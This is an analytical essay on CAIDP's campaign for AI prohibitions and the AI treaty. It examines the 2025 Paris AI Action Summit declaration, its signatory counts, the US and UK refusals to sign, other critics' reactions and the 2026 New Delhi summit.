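Sceptics object that bans are hard to define, become outdated and invite exceptions. Much of this has been true of the bans that CAIDP supports. A forbidden score was hard to define when the Universal Guidelines were drafted, and their 2018 list does not include a ban on emotion recognition at work, which EU legislators thought necessary six years later. Biometric surveillance is the best example of exceptions. ECNL (2024) reports that civil society groups wanted the AI Act to prohibit it completely. After years of negotiation, the Act banned only some police uses of real-time identification in public places, with what ECNL calls "major loopholes".

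In partial reply, *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* argues that the ban on social scoring is useful in Europe even though credit and welfare scoring remain legal, because its flexible wording lets it complement the EU's existing data protection rule on automated decisions. A ban based on how a system treats people, rather than on how the technology works, should also stay relevant for longer. But the welfare office may not know whether its data came from an "unrelated" context until a regulator or court decides, which makes the ban rather like the case-by-case assessment it was supposed to replace.

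Supporters of international red lines also point to arms control. The Mine Ban Treaty succeeded without the largest military powers, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. But AI would be harder to inspect than chemical weapons, which inspectors can find and weigh. In a speech that CAIDP reproduces, Guterres warned the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

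This difference is probably a bigger problem for limits on capabilities than for the bans CAIDP wants. A ministry that scores its population needs staff, contracts and a budget, and the people it treats badly may complain. But intelligence agencies can keep most of that secret. The AI Act and the AI treaty also both have wide national security exemptions, which CAIDP Europe worries could gradually extend to all law enforcement.

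## What did the summit produce, and how did CAIDP respond?

The Paris declaration is a short, non-binding statement of shared aims. Fifty-eight countries endorsed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. It doesn't ban any use of AI or mention the AI treaty. There is no known CAIDP reaction to the declaration or to either refusal.

### What the governments agreed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities its signatories share: wider access to AI; AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; uses of AI that improve work; environmental sustainability; and better coordination between the many bodies that deal with AI governance.

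The most concrete initiative is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, founded by Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It is meant to support open public resources for AI, including data, models, computing power and audits. The signatories also welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and propose a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The text gives no budget or deadline for any of these.

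On governance, the signatories reaffirm an existing promise to start a UN dialogue and an international scientific panel on AI. They also call for "a global reflection" on a long list of subjects that includes safety, human rights law, consumer protection and intellectual property. A footnote limits the whole statement to civil uses of AI, so the ban on autonomous weapons that CAIDP supports was outside its scope from the beginning. (The list of subjects nevertheless includes humanitarian law, which mostly governs armed conflict.)

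The wording was almost final before the leaders arrived. On 7 February, the Council of the European Union (2025), which represents the EU's national governments, circulated a draft under the same title. In the draft, the signatories said they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance, but in the final version they only take note of discussions in other forums. The other changes are trivial, so nobody removed a reference to the treaty or a ban in the last four days. If a government ever proposed such a reference, the proposal had failed before the draft circulated.

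### How close did the declaration come to CAIDP's requests?

CAIDP published its general list of recommendations in April 2025, two months after the summit, so governments cannot fairly be blamed for not answering it. But several of the demands were already years old, and the list is still the best available measure of how far the result could have satisfied CAIDP.

| CAIDP's request | Closest wording in the declaration | What is missing |
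|---|---|---|
| Support for the AI treaty | Acknowledges "the works" of the Council of Europe, among others | The treaty's name, and any call to sign or ratify |
| Prohibitions | None | Any forbidden use or behaviour |
| Human oversight and a termination obligation | AI should be "human-centric" | Any duty to supervise a system or shut it down |
| Enforcement of existing frameworks | Acknowledges the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's work | Any promise to carry them out |
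| Transparency and a way to contest decisions | Promises to "continue the work on AI transparency" | Any right to an explanation or a challenge |
| A UN Special Rapporteur | Supports the UN dialogue and scientific panel | The rapporteur |
| Liability rules | Lists consumer protection as a subject for reflection | Liability |

The declaration is strongest on human rights in general. Its signatories want AI to be "human rights based", a commitment that a summit devoted to investment didn't have to make. However, the declaration never mentions "democracy" or "rule of law", although CAIDP's work and the AI treaty both rest on them. The drafters may have left these words out to include China, whose support DW (2025) noted in its report on the refusals. CAIDP would also have found some common ground on energy, the first item in its advice to the White House that March, but the summit produced an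 observatory, while CAIDP wanted systems that use less energy.

The declaration's reference to the Council of Europe's "works" presumably covers the treaty. Quoting it to a reluctant government wouldn't help a campaigner much, because the same sentence also acknowledges the African Union's AI strategy, several UN texts and the G20. The Council of Europe, which sponsored the treaty, signed the declaration even though the text doesn't name the treaty.

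The Council of Europe (2025) announced that Canada and Japan signed the AI treaty in Paris on 11 February, the summit's last day. This was the closest result to CAIDP's main request, though it was separate from the summit declaration. Two signatures are a small result, but both governments took a step towards binding obligations on the same day that they endorsed the non-binding declaration, which suggests that the summit could have been a useful occasion to collect more signatures.

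### How many signed?

News reports and official copies support at least four different totals of signatories. The French presidency's list has 73 numbered lines. The first 58 are for states, but Estonia appears twice, so the list includes 57 states. The other 15 lines are for organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and two advocacy groups with interests close to CAIDP's, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the European consumer organisation BEUC. CAIDP isn't on the list.

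The copy of the AI Action Summit statement on the Canadian prime minister's website includes Cambodia and lists Estonia only once, which makes 58 countries. It also lists the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. The common figure of 60 probably comes from this count, although PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), citing Reuters, describes all 60 as countries.

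The figure of 61 is harder to explain. CSIS counts "61 countries and regional blocs", while Computer Weekly's *UK and US refuse to sign inclusive AI statement* counts 61 countries. Neither count matches the official lists. Somebody may have taken the number from the French list, where line 61 is the European Commission "and the 27 member states". That would be a mistake, since all 27 are also listed separately and lines 59 and 60 are UNESCO and the UN. The best count of countries is 58.

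### Why Britain refused

Downing Street first said that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration and would only join initiatives in the national interest. It didn't say which parts, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson then told the *Financial Times*, whose report CSIS quotes, that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. Jackson (2025) reported in *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* that Alex Norris, a British minister, denied that the aim had been to side with the United States.

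The complaint about clarity is fair, since the signatories' only plans for AI governance after Paris were to reflect, hold dialogues and avoid duplication. The complaint about security is also accurate, since the declaration has nothing on AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons. Still, vagueness is a strange reason to reject a non-binding text, because a vague promise is easy to keep, and Britain could have signed and published its reservations. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that relations with Washington played some part, but there is no direct evidence for this, and Norris denied it on the record.

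In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact complained that not signing the statement damaged the country's standing. The concern is understandable, since Britain had started the summit series at Bletchley only 15 months earlier.

### Why the United States refused

The United States gave no immediate explanation for not signing. Vice President JD Vance had already told the delegates that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and he had criticised European rules in particular. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that confirmation of the US and UK refusals came after this speech. Vance argued against regulation in general and did not explain an objection to the declaration's text, though many accounts understandably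 treat the speech as the reason for the US refusal.

The argument fits the declaration badly, because the text doesn't contain the word "regulation" and wouldn't require an American company to do anything. Commentators therefore looked for other motives. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, an expert comment published after the summit, suggests that some people may see "ideological bias" in the calls for inclusive AI and for respecting international frameworks. It connects this with Donald Trump's executive order against federal censorship and with Vance's warning about foreign governments that "tighten screws" on American technology companies.

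This explanation is plausible but remains an inference. An administration that objected to both diversity policies and international oversight would have disliked the declaration's title, but the US government had said only that it opposed heavy regulation, especially Europe's, and that it wouldn't sign.

### Why sign a treaty and then refuse a declaration?

Both countries had signed the AI treaty five months before the summit, so refusing a text with no legal force looks inconsistent.

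The change of government largely explains the US position. Joe Biden's administration signed the treaty, and Trump took office three weeks before the summit. CAIDP had been lobbying for American support since at least November 2023, when its newsletter, CAIDP (2023), reported that it had asked the US Senate to back the treaty, which was still being negotiated. After January 2025, CAIDP had to make the same case to an administration that had not chosen to sign.

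Britain is a more interesting case because the same Labour government made both decisions. This was possible partly because signing the treaty constrained it very little. The treaty's duties are hard to enforce, and a member country can leave by notifying the Council of Europe, as Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* points out.

The security objection doesn't by itself explain why Britain rejected the Paris statement after signing the Council of Europe's treaty, which also largely leaves out national security. Britain may have expected different things from the two texts. The treaty was always about human rights, whereas Britain had created the summits to deal with dangerous AI and had reason to be disappointed when the third one mostly discussed other subjects. If so, the refusal in Paris is little evidence of whether Britain will ratify the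 treaty. Neither refusal had any legal effect on the 2024 signatures.

CAIDP's later documents contain no sign that it treated the refusals as a turning point. A month later it asked the Trump administration to ratify the treaty, and that April it ranked Britain in its top five, though the grades may largely reflect earlier policy. CAIDP also lists a statement on AI governance to India's technology ministry, dated 28 February, just over two weeks after India co-chaired the Paris meeting. None of this amounts to a reaction, and it isn't evidence of approval or indifference.

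### What did other critics say?

Other groups did publish their views on the summit, and those concerned with human rights took a position very similar to CAIDP's general one. Before the leaders met, Amnesty International's *AI Action Summit must meaningfully center binding and enforceable regulation* (2025) called for people harmed by AI to have access to remedies. Amnesty argued that remedies depend on a right to information about how a system works and to an explanation of the decisions it supports. The declaration offers neither. Afterwards, *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025), from the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, accused the summit of "paying lip service to human rights" while moving towards deregulation. ARTICLE 19 was objecting to the whole event, including the investment announcements.

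AlgorithmWatch, which had worked with CAIDP on the treaty, was also critical but welcomed the attention to AI's own sustainability. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, thought that this debate had entered international politics and was "there to stay". That is a reasonable claim about the agenda, but the declaration itself promises only discussion, knowledge-sharing and an observatory.

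Safety specialists had a different complaint. Encode, a youth-led advocacy organisation, was alarmed by the "conspicuous erasure of safety risks" from the final agreement. The signatories did mention safety several times and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the only danger they explicitly called a risk was AI's effect on information integrity, meaning roughly how far people can trust what they read and see. Encode's description is close to correct for the dangers that worried it most, because the signatories didn't mention losing control of advanced systems or AI helping someone build a biological weapon.

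The two groups of critics wanted rules about different things, but they agreed that voluntary promises weren't enough. Encode also asked for "enforceable commitments". The columnist Parmy Olson thought the agreement would do "almost nothing" to make AI safer and, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, wanted the next meeting to establish more concrete oversight. Torchio connects the two concerns most directly in *The Paris Summit*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre in Brussels. She regretted the loss of focus on safety and urged Europe to keep enforcing its digital laws and not to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm. CAIDP's list also includes liability.

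Experts who spoke to Euronews at the summit were harsher still, and Davies (2025) took its headline, *Devoid of any meaning*, from one of them. The phrase goes a little too far, since nine countries did set up a platform for public interest AI, but it is hard to dispute as a description of the paragraphs on governance.

### Did the India summit go further?

The next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration drew wider support than the Paris one. This time both the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations.

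The New Delhi declaration came no closer to what CAIDP wanted. It was again non-binding, and it contained no call for governments to ratify the AI treaty and no red lines. Its main themes were access to AI, economic development, skills and voluntary cooperation, including a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. The United States endorsed the declaration without changing its position on international rules. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright.

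According to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), Trump himself repeated his opposition to international regulation in his speech to the UN General Assembly that September, and announced that his government would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". His administration could evidently accept a declaration that left every country free to do as it liked. A text with the commitments CAIDP has asked for, such as a promise to ratify the treaty, would almost certainly have lost the American endorsement again, and India, as host, had little reason to risk that.
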